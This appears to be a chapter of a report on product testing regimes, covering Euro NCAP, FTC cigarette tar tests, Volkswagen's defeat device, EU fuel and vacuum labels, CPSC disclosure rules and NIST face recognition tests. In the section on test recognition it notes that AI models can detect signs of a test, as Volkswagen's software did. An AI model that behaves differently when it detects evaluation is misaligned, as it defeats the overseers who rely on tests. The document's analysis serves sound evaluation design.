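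Euro NCAP's current scheme divides safety into four stages, each worth up to 100 points. To earn a given number of stars, a car must reach the threshold for that rating in every stage. The *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) sets lower thresholds for two of the stages during the first two years.

| Stage | What it covers | Points for five stars in 2026 | In 2027 | After 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
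| Safe driving | Driver monitoring, seat belt checks, speed assistance | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Crash avoidance | Automatic braking, lane keeping | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash protection | Frontal, side and rear impacts, pedestrians and cyclists | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash safety | Rescue information, emergency calls, getting people out | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Each lower star level requires 10 fewer points. Suppose a car scores 82, 85, 91 and 68 in the four stages in 2028. Its weighted average is about 86, but the 68 for post-crash safety limits it to three stars. Euro NCAP uses the weighted average only to choose the best car in each class at the end of the year. In the first three stages only, a car can make up a shortfall of up to 5 points with a surplus from a neighbouring stage.

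Euro NCAP also has rules it calls backstops, which resemble Stiftung Warentest's downgrades. For example, a car cannot get five stars if its protection for any one part of the body falls in the lowest category, whatever its total score.

The 2026 revision also makes it harder for manufacturers to design cars specifically for the test. Euro NCAP now uses a wider range of body sizes, partly through computer simulation, and evaluates driver assistance on public roads as well as on the track. Drivers may switch off a system that brakes or steers when it shouldn't, so a system that does well on the track may be of little use in practice. If drivers would find a car's systems unacceptable, Euro NCAP may withhold its star rating after contacting the manufacturer. This penalty is strange because a buyer would learn more from a bad rating than from a missing one.

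Frequent changes to the tests make old and new ratings hard to compare, so a five-star car from 2015 might not get five stars today. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that a rating normally stays valid for six or seven years.

### The manufacturers' part in the tests

Critics of these programmes can point out that the companies being tested help shape the tests. Euro NCAP drew on the work of several outside groups when it prepared its tests of automatic emergency braking. The parts suppliers Continental and Bosch supported one group, and Volvo and Continental supported another. All three companies stood to gain from a test that rewarded the technology they sold. The industry's attitude has changed completely since 1997. According to the European Commission, Fiat's chief executive said at Euro NCAP's tenth anniversary that Europe's manufacturers were "proud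 to be associated with this initiative".

The usual defence of letting manufacturers help write the test protocol is that testers need their technical knowledge, especially for new equipment, and that manufacturers do not get a vote. In 2016 Euro NCAP's members were governments, motoring clubs, a consumer federation and an insurance research centre. Evidence from real crashes is a better defence. Van Ratingen and colleagues cite a six-country study in which automatic braking at low speeds cut rear-end crashes by 38 percent. Euro NCAP supported the study, so it is not fully independent, but it measured crashes on the road rather than scores on the protocol.

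Manufacturers' influence over timing is easier to see. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver assistance technologies to its programme from the 2026 model year. The following April, the main American carmakers' association asked for a delay of at least a year. *NHTSA Delays New Car Rating Updates for One Year at Industry Request* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that the agency had agreed. The carmakers had a fair complaint, because NHTSA had not yet published the test procedures for pedestrian protection, so they could not sensibly redesign their cars to meet them.

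NHTSA did not accept the whole argument. It replied that NCAP informs consumers and does not enforce a legal minimum, so most cars don't have to pass a new test when it starts. It also defended awarding a checkmark for each driver assistance technology that passes. The share of vehicles with a forward collision warning that met its criteria rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. NHTSA awards these checkmarks based on manufacturers' own statements that their systems pass, so companies have a more direct role than in a crash test.

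According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), NHTSA proposed in August 2026 a further delay of two years for its new overall ratings. It also proposed dropping a side airbag test whose results were hard to reproduce and had shown no correlation with real injuries.

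## Cigarette and car-emission tests that manufacturers designed around

NHTSA can compare its crash tests with police records of real crashes. The FTC, the American advertising regulator, had no such check when it began testing cigarettes for tar and nicotine in 1967 and publishing the yields by brand. The published yields fell for decades, while smokers kept inhaling about the same amounts. Regulators of diesel cars later had a similar problem, because some models polluted much more on the road than in laboratory tests.

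### One puff a minute

In the 1950s cigarette manufacturers advertised tar figures measured in different ways, so smokers could not compare them. This "tar derby" ended in 1960, when the industry agreed with the FTC to drop such claims. Peeler's *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission*, a history by an FTC official, explains why the agency later allowed tar claims again. The Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and in 1966 the Public Health Service said that less tar and nicotine would probably mean less harm. The FTC then allowed manufacturers to advertise yields measured by one standard method, and it set up its own laboratory. After the FTC proposed in 1970 to make disclosure compulsory, the main manufacturers agreed among themselves to print the laboratory's ratings in their advertisements.

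The FTC's machine drew a 35-millilitre puff over two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette burned down to a set length. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001) traces these settings to tobacco industry researchers, who chose them arbitrarily in the 1930s.

The FTC knew that people did not smoke like this. "No two human smokers smoke in the same way," it wrote in 1967. To imitate an average smoker, it would have had to define one, and any manufacturer with a poor rating could have attacked the definition. A uniform method avoided that argument and still seemed to allow comparisons. A smoker would take in half as much tar from a 10 mg cigarette as from a 20 mg one, provided they smoked both in the same way. This reasoning fails if a cigarette's design changes how people smoke it.

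### Holes in the filter

The average tar yield of American cigarettes, weighted by sales, fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997. Manufacturers lowered the yield partly by reducing the number of puffs the testing machine took. Faster-burning paper did this, and so did a longer paper wrap around the filter, because the machine stopped 3 mm short of the wrap. A smoker could still burn the tobacco under it.

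The most important change was ventilation. Manufacturers made rings of tiny holes in the filter, usually 11 to 15 mm from the mouth end, so that each puff drew in air that diluted the smoke. In a test of 32 American brands, air from the holes made up between 0 and 83 percent of a puff.

A smoker can make up for the air by taking a bigger puff. If a fraction D of the puff is air, the volume needed to get as much smoke as from an unventilated cigarette on the machine is:

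V = 35 ml ÷ (1 − D)

For a Marlboro Light, with 23 percent air, V is 45 ml. A puff that size takes no special effort, since the average puff across 32 studies was 43 ml. Smokers in those studies waited 34 seconds between puffs, compared with the machine's 58, so they drew roughly twice as much per minute. For a cigarette with 83 percent air, V is 206 ml, which is too much for one comfortable puff, but the smoker can puff more often or cover the holes with lips or fingers.

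Researchers measured the effect of covering the holes by taping them over on a 4 mg cigarette and putting it back in a smoking machine:

| Holes | Tar | Nicotine | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All open | 4.4 mg | 0.45 mg | 4.5 mg |
| Half covered | 7.0 mg | 0.73 mg | 7.8 mg |
| All covered | 12.6 mg | 0.98 mg | 17.7 mg |

The size of this effect varies between studies. Industry researchers who covered half the holes of a similar cigarette found 27 percent more tar, compared with 60 percent in the table. Covering the holes of Marlboro Lights did not change the carbon monoxide in smokers' breath. But smokers of lightly ventilated cigarettes can compensate by taking slightly larger puffs, so they have little need to cover the holes. Most smokers did not know the holes were there.

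Smokers puff harder on weaker cigarettes, so a machine's ranking of brands can disappear when people smoke them. The industry's defence, made by a contributor to an earlier National Cancer Institute volume, was that changing the machine's settings does not alter how cigarettes rank against one another. That may be true of a machine, which treats every brand alike, but it does not show that the ranking holds for smokers.

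### The Barclay filter

In January 1981 the tobacco company Brown & Williamson launched Barclay nationally as a 1 mg tar cigarette, one of the lowest claims on the market. Most ventilated cigarettes mix air and smoke inside the filter. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1983), Barclay had four separate channels that carried air directly into the smoker's mouth. The testing machine held the cigarette gently and left the channels open, but a smoker's lips could squeeze them shut or cover the ends.

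Two competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris, complained to the FTC. According to Judge Bork (1985) in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*, the agency collected studies from the manufacturers instead of running its own experiments. These included blood measurements that Brown & Williamson used to defend the rating. The agency hired three experts on tobacco chemistry to evaluate the studies. All three found that Barclay gave smokers substantially more tar than other cigarettes with the same rating, and their estimates ranged from 3 to 7 mg. In June 1982 the FTC announced that its method did not measure Barclay accurately, and it later deleted the rating.

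Brown & Williamson kept advertising 1 mg of tar, now "by a recognized method". The courts held that this was literally true but deceptive. Smokers had seen official ratings in advertisements for 12 years and were unlikely to notice new wording in small print. But the appeals court thought the trial judge's ban on unapproved tar figures was too broad and sent it back to be narrowed.

In its defence, Brown & Williamson had argued that the FTC's whole rating system was so flawed that it was deceptive. The trial judge accepted that the company had raised serious questions, but found that the system still gave smokers some useful comparisons and that nobody had proposed a better one. The company's argument was obviously self-interested, but later evidence mostly supported it.

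The FTC asked for comments on the wider problem in 1983. The American heart, lung and cancer associations wanted research into what smokers actually took in. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and American Brands replied that smokers' compensation was not relevant to the test method. The FTC kept the method, partly because studies at the time suggested that falling tar yields had reduced deaths from lung cancer.

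In 1987 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its cigarette-testing laboratory, chiefly to save money. An industry body, the Tobacco Institute Testing Laboratory, took over most of the testing by the same method, and the FTC went on publishing the results. An FTC contractor made unannounced visits to check the work. Such visits can catch false measurements, but smokers could learn little from these measurements even though they were accurate.

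### Lower yields, same disease

The National Cancer Institute's 2001 review found that smokers who chose to switch to lower-yield brands appeared to compensate completely for the missing nicotine. Cigarettes deliver tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, so these smokers kept up their tar intake as well.

The evidence on disease was harder to interpret. Many studies had found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes than among other smokers. But in two very large American Cancer Society studies run more than 20 years apart, smokers in the later study had a higher risk of lung cancer, although their cigarettes had much lower machine yields. The increase remained after researchers adjusted for how many cigarettes people smoked and for how long.

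The review suggested two reasons why comparisons between groups of smokers might mislead. People who choose low-tar brands tend to worry about their health, so they may be more likely to quit later. They may also smoke more cigarettes a day to make up for the weaker smoke, in which case a study that adjusts for the number of cigarettes would hide part of the harm. The National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence did not show a public health benefit from 50 years of changes in cigarette design. This does not prove that there was no benefit, but the review put the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a cigarette was safer.

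The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2008), 27 of the 36 comments it received supported the withdrawal, and the four major American manufacturers opposed it. They warned of confusion, and Philip Morris predicted a new tar derby. Lorillard proposed a disclaimer such as "results may vary". The FTC thought disclaimers inadequate. It was telling consumers in its own leaflet not to trust the numbers, while manufacturers implied in their advertisements that the agency endorsed them. The FTC did not ban tar figures, but manufacturers could no longer attach its name to them.

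The ratings probably misled smokers more than having no official ratings would have. Smokers who feared cancer seemed to have a choice besides quitting or accepting the risk, which was to switch to cigarettes with lower ratings. The National Cancer Institute found that many did so as an alternative to quitting, though nobody knows how many would otherwise have quit. Smokers might have been suspicious of a manufacturer's own figures, but these seemed to have the backing of the agency that prosecutes false advertising. The manufacturers were right that competing private figures could also mislead, as they had in the 1950s, but the 1960 agreement had stopped those claims without any official test.

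In a statement attached to the 2008 notice, FTC Commissioner Jon Leibowitz wrote that tobacco companies had known decades earlier, from their own research, that lower yields did not mean smokers took in less smoke, and had never given the agency that research.

### How a car recognises a laboratory

Cigarette manufacturers relied on smokers to behave differently from the machine. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that themselves behaved differently during a test.

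The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on laboratory measurements of a car's exhaust to approve it for sale. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place, and a driver follows a published pattern of speeds called a drive cycle. Every car goes through the same pattern, so the results are comparable.

A drive cycle fixes the car's speed, and therefore the distance it has travelled, at every second. The European cycle of the time covered about 11 kilometres in just under 20 minutes. A car's software can store the expected distance for each moment after the engine starts and check whether the car stays close to it. Few real journeys would match for long. The software can also check the steering wheel, which hardly moves on the test rollers. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to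 Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the inputs to Volkswagen's software included the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.

Software like this does not need to be very accurate. It can start every journey in a clean mode and leave that mode when the readings stop matching the test. If it misclassifies an ordinary drive as a test, the car runs clean for a few extra minutes, which is almost no disadvantage to the manufacturer.

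According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers began work on a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that they could not both meet the stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, and make a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so they decided to cheat the test.

### Three cars on the road in California

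The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests that exposed the difference. It knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, records that the ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were stricter, to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible; the researchers were not looking for fraud. The ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 for the work, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

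In the spring of 2013 the university's engineers fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. The American limit was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

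| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | Not tested |
| Five road routes | 15 to 35 times the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the hilly route |
| Long highway trip | Not driven | 6 times the limit on average | Not driven |

The engineers had checked all three cars for faults before the tests and found none. The road tests began with warm engines, which favoured the cars because warm engines normally emit less than cold ones. Vehicle B met the limit on flat highway at a steady 120 km/h, so its emission controls could work outside a laboratory.

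Thompson and colleagues identified the cars only by letter, made no accusation, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. Three cars are too few to show how common a problem is, but a difference of this size between two measurements of the same car needs an explanation. In September 2015 the university confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens.

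The EPA and the California regulator began questioning Volkswagen after the report came out in May 2014. In December the company announced a voluntary recall to update the cars' software. California tested the repaired cars and still found too much NOx. The two agencies refused to approve Volkswagen's diesel models for 2016 until it explained the results. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the California regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device". The threat to withhold approval seems to have done more to get this admission than the measurements alone, since Volkswagen had disputed those for over a year.

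The EPA issued its violation notice on 18 September. The software was in nearly half a million American cars (Yacobucci, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, 2015), and their emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The EPA also told all manufacturers that it would supplement its standard laboratory procedure with tests for defeat devices (NACS, *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*, 2015). It would not tell them what the extra tests would be.

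American law already required manufacturers to declare and justify any software or hardware that changes how the emission controls work (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen had not declared its software. The rule could not prevent the fraud, but it made the concealment an offence in itself. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the form of the official test, which measured only tailpipe emissions and always measured them in the same way. They found the cheating code by analysing the engine software.

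### Europe's fuel figures and road tests

European manufacturers could get flattering official fuel figures without hidden software. Fuel records from drivers and company fleets show that new European cars used about 8 percent more fuel than their official figures in 2001, and about 40 percent more by the mid-2010s. The laboratory test hardly changed in that time. The gap grew largely because manufacturers got better at using the freedom the rules gave them. For example, they could test a car at up to 30°C with hard tyres, and then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4 percent below the one they measured.

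Drivers spent more on fuel than they had expected. Governments lost tax revenue because many of them based car taxes on the official figures. Part of the apparent fall in carbon dioxide emissions from Europe's cars occurred only in laboratory tests.

In 2017 the European Union began replacing the old drive cycle with a faster and more varied one. This narrowed the gap, but fuel meters built into cars first registered in 2021 showed that petrol and diesel models still used about 20 percent more fuel than their new official figures. Plug-in hybrids used about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because the official calculation assumed that owners would charge them far more often than they did.

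Europe dealt with NOx by testing cars on the road, a reform that was under way before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) had collected measurements from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars, and most of the European data came from members of the group drafting the new rules. From September 2017, new models had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as the laboratory test. Regulators at first allowed them to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly to give manufacturers time to redesign their cars.

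Courts have also narrowed the excuses for weaker emission controls outside the laboratory. In July 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on Volkswagens whose replacement software reduced exhaust cleaning below 15°C, above 33°C or at altitudes over 1,000 metres. Manufacturers had argued that such limits protect the engine. The court held that a defeat device cannot be justified if it operates for most of the year in normal driving. ICCT believes the ruling makes many older diesel cars illegal.

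### A vacuum cleaner with no dust in it

From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the European Union had to carry a label that graded their energy use and how well they cleaned. The European Commission had specified that they be tested with an empty bag or dust container. Dyson, a British manufacturer of bagless cleaners, argued in court that other designs lose suction or draw more power as they fill with dust, so tests on empty machines favoured its competitors.

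The Commission's defence resembled the FTC's reason for using a fixed puff. It said different laboratories might not get the same result from a cleaner loaded with dust, and a label is useless if the grade depends on the laboratory. The EU's General Court accepted this in 2015, but the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court annulled the label rules because the underlying law required information about energy consumption during use, and people do not use vacuum cleaners empty. The test therefore had to come as close as possible to real conditions, with some dust in the container, while remaining scientifically valid.

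Dyson won with a legal argument that a smoker could not have used against the FTC, because the FTC's programme never promised to measure actual intake. As a result, shoppers lost the label in January 2019. Dyson then claimed €176 million in damages, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2021, so a regulator that chooses an unlawful test method does not automatically have to pay for lost sales.

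### Three failures and their remedies

These cases involve three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

| Failure | Example | What regulators or courts did |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol is unrealistic | Vacuum cleaners tested empty | Struck down the label |
| The manufacturer tunes the product to a known protocol | Ventilated cigarettes, cars prepared for fuel tests | Withdrew approval of the cigarette test, replaced the drive cycle |
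| The product recognises the test | Volkswagen's diesels | Measured emissions on the road, added undisclosed tests, prosecuted |

An unrealistic protocol can mislead buyers even if every manufacturer is honest. The tester has to either change the conditions, which usually makes the results less repeatable, or stop publishing the figure. The FTC stopped publishing its figures because scientists could not agree on a better smoking test.

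Manufacturers can tune a product even to a realistic test if the test never changes. For example, some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side for a crash test that reproduced a type of collision that really happens. The tester needs to vary the conditions, or keep some of them secret, so that the cheapest way to score well is to make a product that works well generally.

Test recognition is the hardest problem to deal with. An unfamiliar drive cycle would have helped against Volkswagen's software, but the software could still have detected the laboratory from a steering wheel that didn't move. The tester has to measure the product in conditions that show no signs of a test, then compare the results with those from the laboratory. The same applies to AI models that can detect signs of a test.

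The categories overlap in some cases. Barclay's filter did not detect the test, but it behaved differently in a machine's holder than between a smoker's lips. Software that weakens exhaust cleaning below 15°C does not need to recognise a test if the laboratory is always warmer than that. Testers could find both problems by changing one condition at a time, without first proving what the manufacturer intended.

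## The US product safety agency and the duty to notify manufacturers before naming them

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's diesels identified the cars only by letter. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates thousands of kinds of household goods, can name a brand, but section 6(b) of its founding law generally requires it to notify the manufacturer first. An American manufacturer can go to court if the CPSC fails to do so. Section 6(b) applies only to the CPSC, so it does not bind NHTSA or the American AI institute. Stiftung Warentest also shows suppliers its measurements before publication, but it does so under a technical standard rather than a statute.

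### Notice, comment and a possible lawsuit

When Congress created the CPSC in 1972, it considered two versions of the rule on publicity. One would have let the agency publish whenever it judged that publication was in the public interest and gave nobody an unfair competitive advantage. Congress chose the stricter version, which manufacturers preferred. A vice president of General Electric had warned that misleading information could do harm if it came out with "the apparent imprimatur of the U.S. Government". The House committee's other reason for strictness was that the agency could demand documents from companies, and so would hold a great deal of information that the public would otherwise never see.

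The current procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, applies when the public could readily identify the manufacturer:

1. At least 15 days before the release, the agency sends the manufacturer a summary of the information and gives it a reasonable opportunity to comment.
2. The agency takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair in the circumstances, and that the release is reasonably related to the purposes of the law.
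3. If the manufacturer says that a document is inaccurate and the agency decides to release it anyway, the agency gives at least five days' notice of the date.
4. Before that date, the manufacturer can ask a federal court to block the release. The court may do so if the agency failed to take reasonable steps. If the agency requests a quick decision for reasons of public health and safety, the court must rule within 30 days.
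5. If the manufacturer asks, the agency publishes the manufacturer's comments along with the information.

The court therefore examines how careful the agency was, much as German judges ask whether a product tester made an honest effort to be accurate. If the agency later finds that it released inaccurate or misleading information that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must take reasonable steps to publish a retraction in a way equivalent to the original release.

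The agency can shorten both notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety requires it. It does not have to give notice if it has sued over an imminent hazard, if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product violates a safety rule, or if the information concerns a rulemaking or a legal proceeding. These exceptions work best for familiar dangers, because a new kind of product can be dangerous without breaking any existing rule.

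A stricter provision covers the reports that companies must file when they learn of a possible dangerous defect. The agency must keep a report confidential unless it issues a formal complaint, accepts a settlement, gets the company's consent or publishes a health and safety finding. The exceptions for imminent hazards and rule violations also apply.

### The television accident reports

The leading case on section 6(b) began with data that could have misled consumers. In 1974 the CPSC was worried about fires and electric shocks from television sets, so it ordered manufacturers to hand over their accident reports since 1969. It received more than 7,600. Two consumer organisations, Consumers Union and the Public Citizen's Health Research Group, asked for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The agency decided to release most of the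 material, including a computer printout that listed the accidents by manufacturer.

The appeals court's opinion in *GTE Sylvania, Incorporated v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, reproduced on OpenJurist, describes the flaws in the data. The agency had asked even for unverified reports and had never clearly defined a "TV-related accident". Some companies reported only fires and shocks, while others also included broken carrying handles and unstable stands. Some companies also kept much better records than others.

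Suppose two manufacturers each sold a million sets. The first had 50 accidents and recorded 40 of them, while the second had 100 and recorded 20. On the printout, the second company would have looked twice as safe, although its sets had twice as many accidents. The agency planned to attach a warning that the data could be misleading, but readers still would not have known which companies had kept poor records.

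Twelve manufacturers sued, and a district court blocked the release temporarily in 1975 and permanently in 1977. It did not block a consultant's report with industry-wide figures. The CPSC appealed, arguing that section 6(b) covered only announcements it made on its own initiative, and that it did not vouch for the accuracy of records by releasing them on request.

At the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Consumer Product Safety Commission et al. v. GTE Sylvania, Inc., et al* (1980), a justice asked the agency's lawyer to suppose that the agency had concluded that a microphone was dangerous and was about to announce it when someone requested the study. The justice asked whether the agency could hand over the study without following section 6(b), and the lawyer said that it could.

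On 9 June 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the manufacturers in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania, Inc.* It held that giving records to a requester is a "public disclosure" in the ordinary sense of the words, and that Congress had not listed such requests among the exceptions. The agency had also complained that checking every requested record would be an enormous burden. The Court called this speculative and told the agency to take it up with Congress.

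A year later, Congress gave manufacturers more protection. It partly reversed course in 2008.

| | 1972 law | After 1981 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | 30 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Further notice if the manufacturer disputes a document | None | 10 days | 5 days |
| Manufacturer can insist on having its comments published | No | Yes | Yes |
| Special secrecy for companies' defect reports | No | Yes | Yes, but the agency can override it with a health and safety finding |

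### The Peloton treadmill

The exercise company Peloton distributed about 125,000 of its Tread+ treadmills in the United States from September 2018. CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023), a settlement Peloton signed without admitting the charges, gives the official chronology. From December 2018 the company received reports, some involving injuries, that the machine had pulled people or objects under its rear end. Peloton began moving a warning label to the rear and considered adding a guard there, but it did not tell the agency.

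On 3 March 2021 Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died under a Tread+ treadmill, and it reported the hazard to the CPSC the next day. By then there had been more than 150 incidents, including the death and 13 injuries. The report left out some customers' contact details, so the agency had to subpoena that information.

Peloton announced the death later in March, and the CPSC said it was investigating. On 13 April Schakowsky (2021), the head of a House subcommittee on consumer protection, complained to the agency that consumers had received no further guidance after more than three weeks. Her letter cited the case of a three-year-old boy whose father had found him trapped under a Tread+ with a serious brain injury. She asked whether section 6(b) or anything else had slowed the agency down.

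By this time, according to The Verge, Peloton had resisted a request to recall the treadmill and was negotiating with the agency over the wording of a warning. On 17 April CPSC (2021) published the warning without Peloton's agreement, using a health and safety finding. The agency told people with small children or pets to stop using the machine and released a video of a child being pulled under one. It knew of 39 incidents, at least one of which was believed to have happened while a parent was running, so locking the treadmill after use would not be enough. It is unclear why this figure was so much lower than the 150 in the settlement.

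Peloton's reply appeared at the bottom of the agency's press release, as section 6(b) requires. The company called the warning "inaccurate and misleading" and said that the treadmill was safe for anyone who followed the instructions. It told Good Morning America that it had been trying to correct errors in the draft, not to delay it. It also said that 23 of the 39 incidents involved children, 15 involved objects and one involved a pet. That count gave Peloton a small point, because the press release described "dozens of incidents of children" going under the machine. But the incidents with objects were also evidence of the hazard, and Peloton did not dispute in its published reply that children had been hurt.

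On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, CPSC (2021) and Peloton announced a recall with full refunds. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised for the company's first response to the recall request. In 2023 the company agreed to pay a penalty of $19,065,000, of which $16,025,000 was for reporting the hazard late and the rest for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. That year the agency also approved a free repair, a rear guard that cuts the power when it touches a person or an object (CPSC, *Peloton Tread Rear Guard Repair Approved*, 2023).

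The agency issued its warning 44 days after Peloton's report. The 15-day notice period accounts for at most about a third of that time, and the agency could have shortened it. The investigation, the subpoena and the recall talks also took time. Section 6(b) probably contributed indirectly as well, because an agency that has to show a court that it took reasonable steps has a reason to keep discussing a draft with a company that objects. Peloton itself caused the longest delay by waiting more than two years after learning of the incidents to report them.

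### Fairness and delay

On the day of the recall, Robert Adler, the agency's acting chairman, called section 6(b) a "gag order" that forces the agency to negotiate with companies, often for weeks, before it issues any safety warning (*Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall of the Peloton*, 2021). This overstates the law, which requires only notice and a chance to comment, but it may well accurately describe what happened in practice.

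Two years earlier, the lawyer Mike Gentine had defended the section in *The CPSC and Consumer Product Information* (2019), pointing out that the agency can shorten the notice period, publish over a company's objections, sue to force a recall, or warn about a whole category of products without naming anyone. A category warning is a poor substitute for naming the product, as it was for battery additives, because a warning about treadmills in general would not have told owners that the Tread+ was the problem.

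Gentine's better argument is that companies must report to the CPSC earlier than carmakers must report to NHTSA. Carmakers have to notify NHTSA once they have identified a safety defect. Companies under the CPSC must report when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect exists, and some of these reports turn out to be wrong. If the CPSC could publish them at once, companies might look for reasons not to file. This justifies protecting the reports, but the stricter provision already does that. It is a weaker reason to make the agency notify manufacturers before publishing its own laboratory results or injuries reported by the public.

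Notice can also catch mistakes like Consumer Reports' infant-seat error. A government agency's mistake could do even more damage, because people trust it more.

*Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that big companies use the section to delay safety information rather than to correct inaccuracies. The group's summary, *CPSC Should Be Allowed to Name Deadly Products Without the Corporate Maker’s*, says that this has contributed to avoidable injuries and deaths, and calls the section an effective veto. "Veto" is too strong for the ordinary procedure, since the agency can publish despite objections. It fits the rule on defect reports better, because getting the company's consent is often the easiest way to release one.

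Both sides agree that companies rarely sue. A fact sheet from the law firm Mintz (2020) describes lawsuits as very rare, and Gentine takes their rarity as a sign that the burden on the agency is light. But the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the section's effect, because a company has no need to sue if the agency softens or postpones a warning to avoid a dispute.

Adler and Gentine give no figures for how many warnings the section has delayed, or by how long. Someone could estimate the effect by comparing warnings about products that break a safety rule, which the agency can name without notice, with warnings about equally dangerous products that break no rule. The comparison would have to start from the date the agency had enough evidence to warn people, so that time spent investigating isn't counted as time spent negotiating.

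Oddly, the law also lets members of the public name a brand in an unverified report under looser rules than the agency must follow for its own considered warnings. Since 2008 the agency has had to run a public database of injury reports, which Gentine notes is outside section 6(b). The report of the boy with the brain injury was in this database.

### Failed reforms

Five days after the Peloton warning, three Democratic members of Congress introduced the Sunshine in Product Safety Act, which would have repealed section 6(b). The Consumer Federation of America (2021) supported the bill. Adler also backed repeal, and NBC News reported that his successor, Alexander Hoehn-Saric, supported a later repeal bill. Neither bill became law.

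The agency also tried to loosen its own regulation on how to apply the section, proposing changes in 2014 and more in 2023. Consumer groups supported the 2014 proposal but thought that the main obstacles would remain, while trade associations said it would lead the agency to release inaccurate information and make companies less willing to cooperate. In August 2025 the agency dropped both proposals. In the notice, CPSC's *Information Disclosure Under Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act* (2025), it said that it had developed other ways to inform the public and did not think the section prevented it from publishing information about specific products.

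This was a striking change from "gag order", given that the statute was the same. The agency's leadership had changed, however, after President Trump dismissed its three Democratic commissioners, including Hoehn-Saric, in May 2025. The Peloton warning gives the new position some support, since the agency published it over the company's objections. But such warnings were unusual then. The National Law Review counted three in the spring of 2021, for treadmills, children's all-terrain vehicles and bed rails. The existing regulation, introduced in CPSC's *General background*, was still in force in August 2026.

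### The European approach

Under the European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, authorities should generally tell the public what a dangerous product is, what risk it poses and what they have done about it. The public website Safety Gate lists such products by brand and model, usually with photographs.

European companies also have a right to be heard, but it applies to the measure an authority plans to take, such as a sales ban. The authority must normally give them at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip the hearing in urgent cases. Safety Gate alerts generally follow a ban, recall or similar step, so a product may have been under investigation for some time before it is named.

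## NIST's tests of commercial face recognition software

The CPSC has to notify a manufacturer before it names a product, whereas developers who want NIST to test their face recognition software agree in advance to let it publish their scores by name. NIST has run these tests since about 2000, long after it stopped testing batteries and other everyday goods. The tests are the closest older precedent for the work of a state AI institute, because a government laboratory ranks commercial AI products whose makers take part voluntarily.

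NIST used to call the programme the Face Recognition Vendor Test. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, the agency has since split the programme in two, and the part that deals with identity is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

### Hidden images and sealed software

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes a test that any developer in the world can enter for free. Developers adapt their software to an interface that NIST specifies and submit it in compiled form, which a computer can run but a person cannot easily read, so their methods stay secret. NIST then runs the software on photographs that the developers never see.

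NIST tests the software on sequestered data, which it withholds from developers. In 2018 its main set held 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people, mostly police mugshots. Few private testers could assemble such a collection, but government agencies already take these photographs for other purposes.

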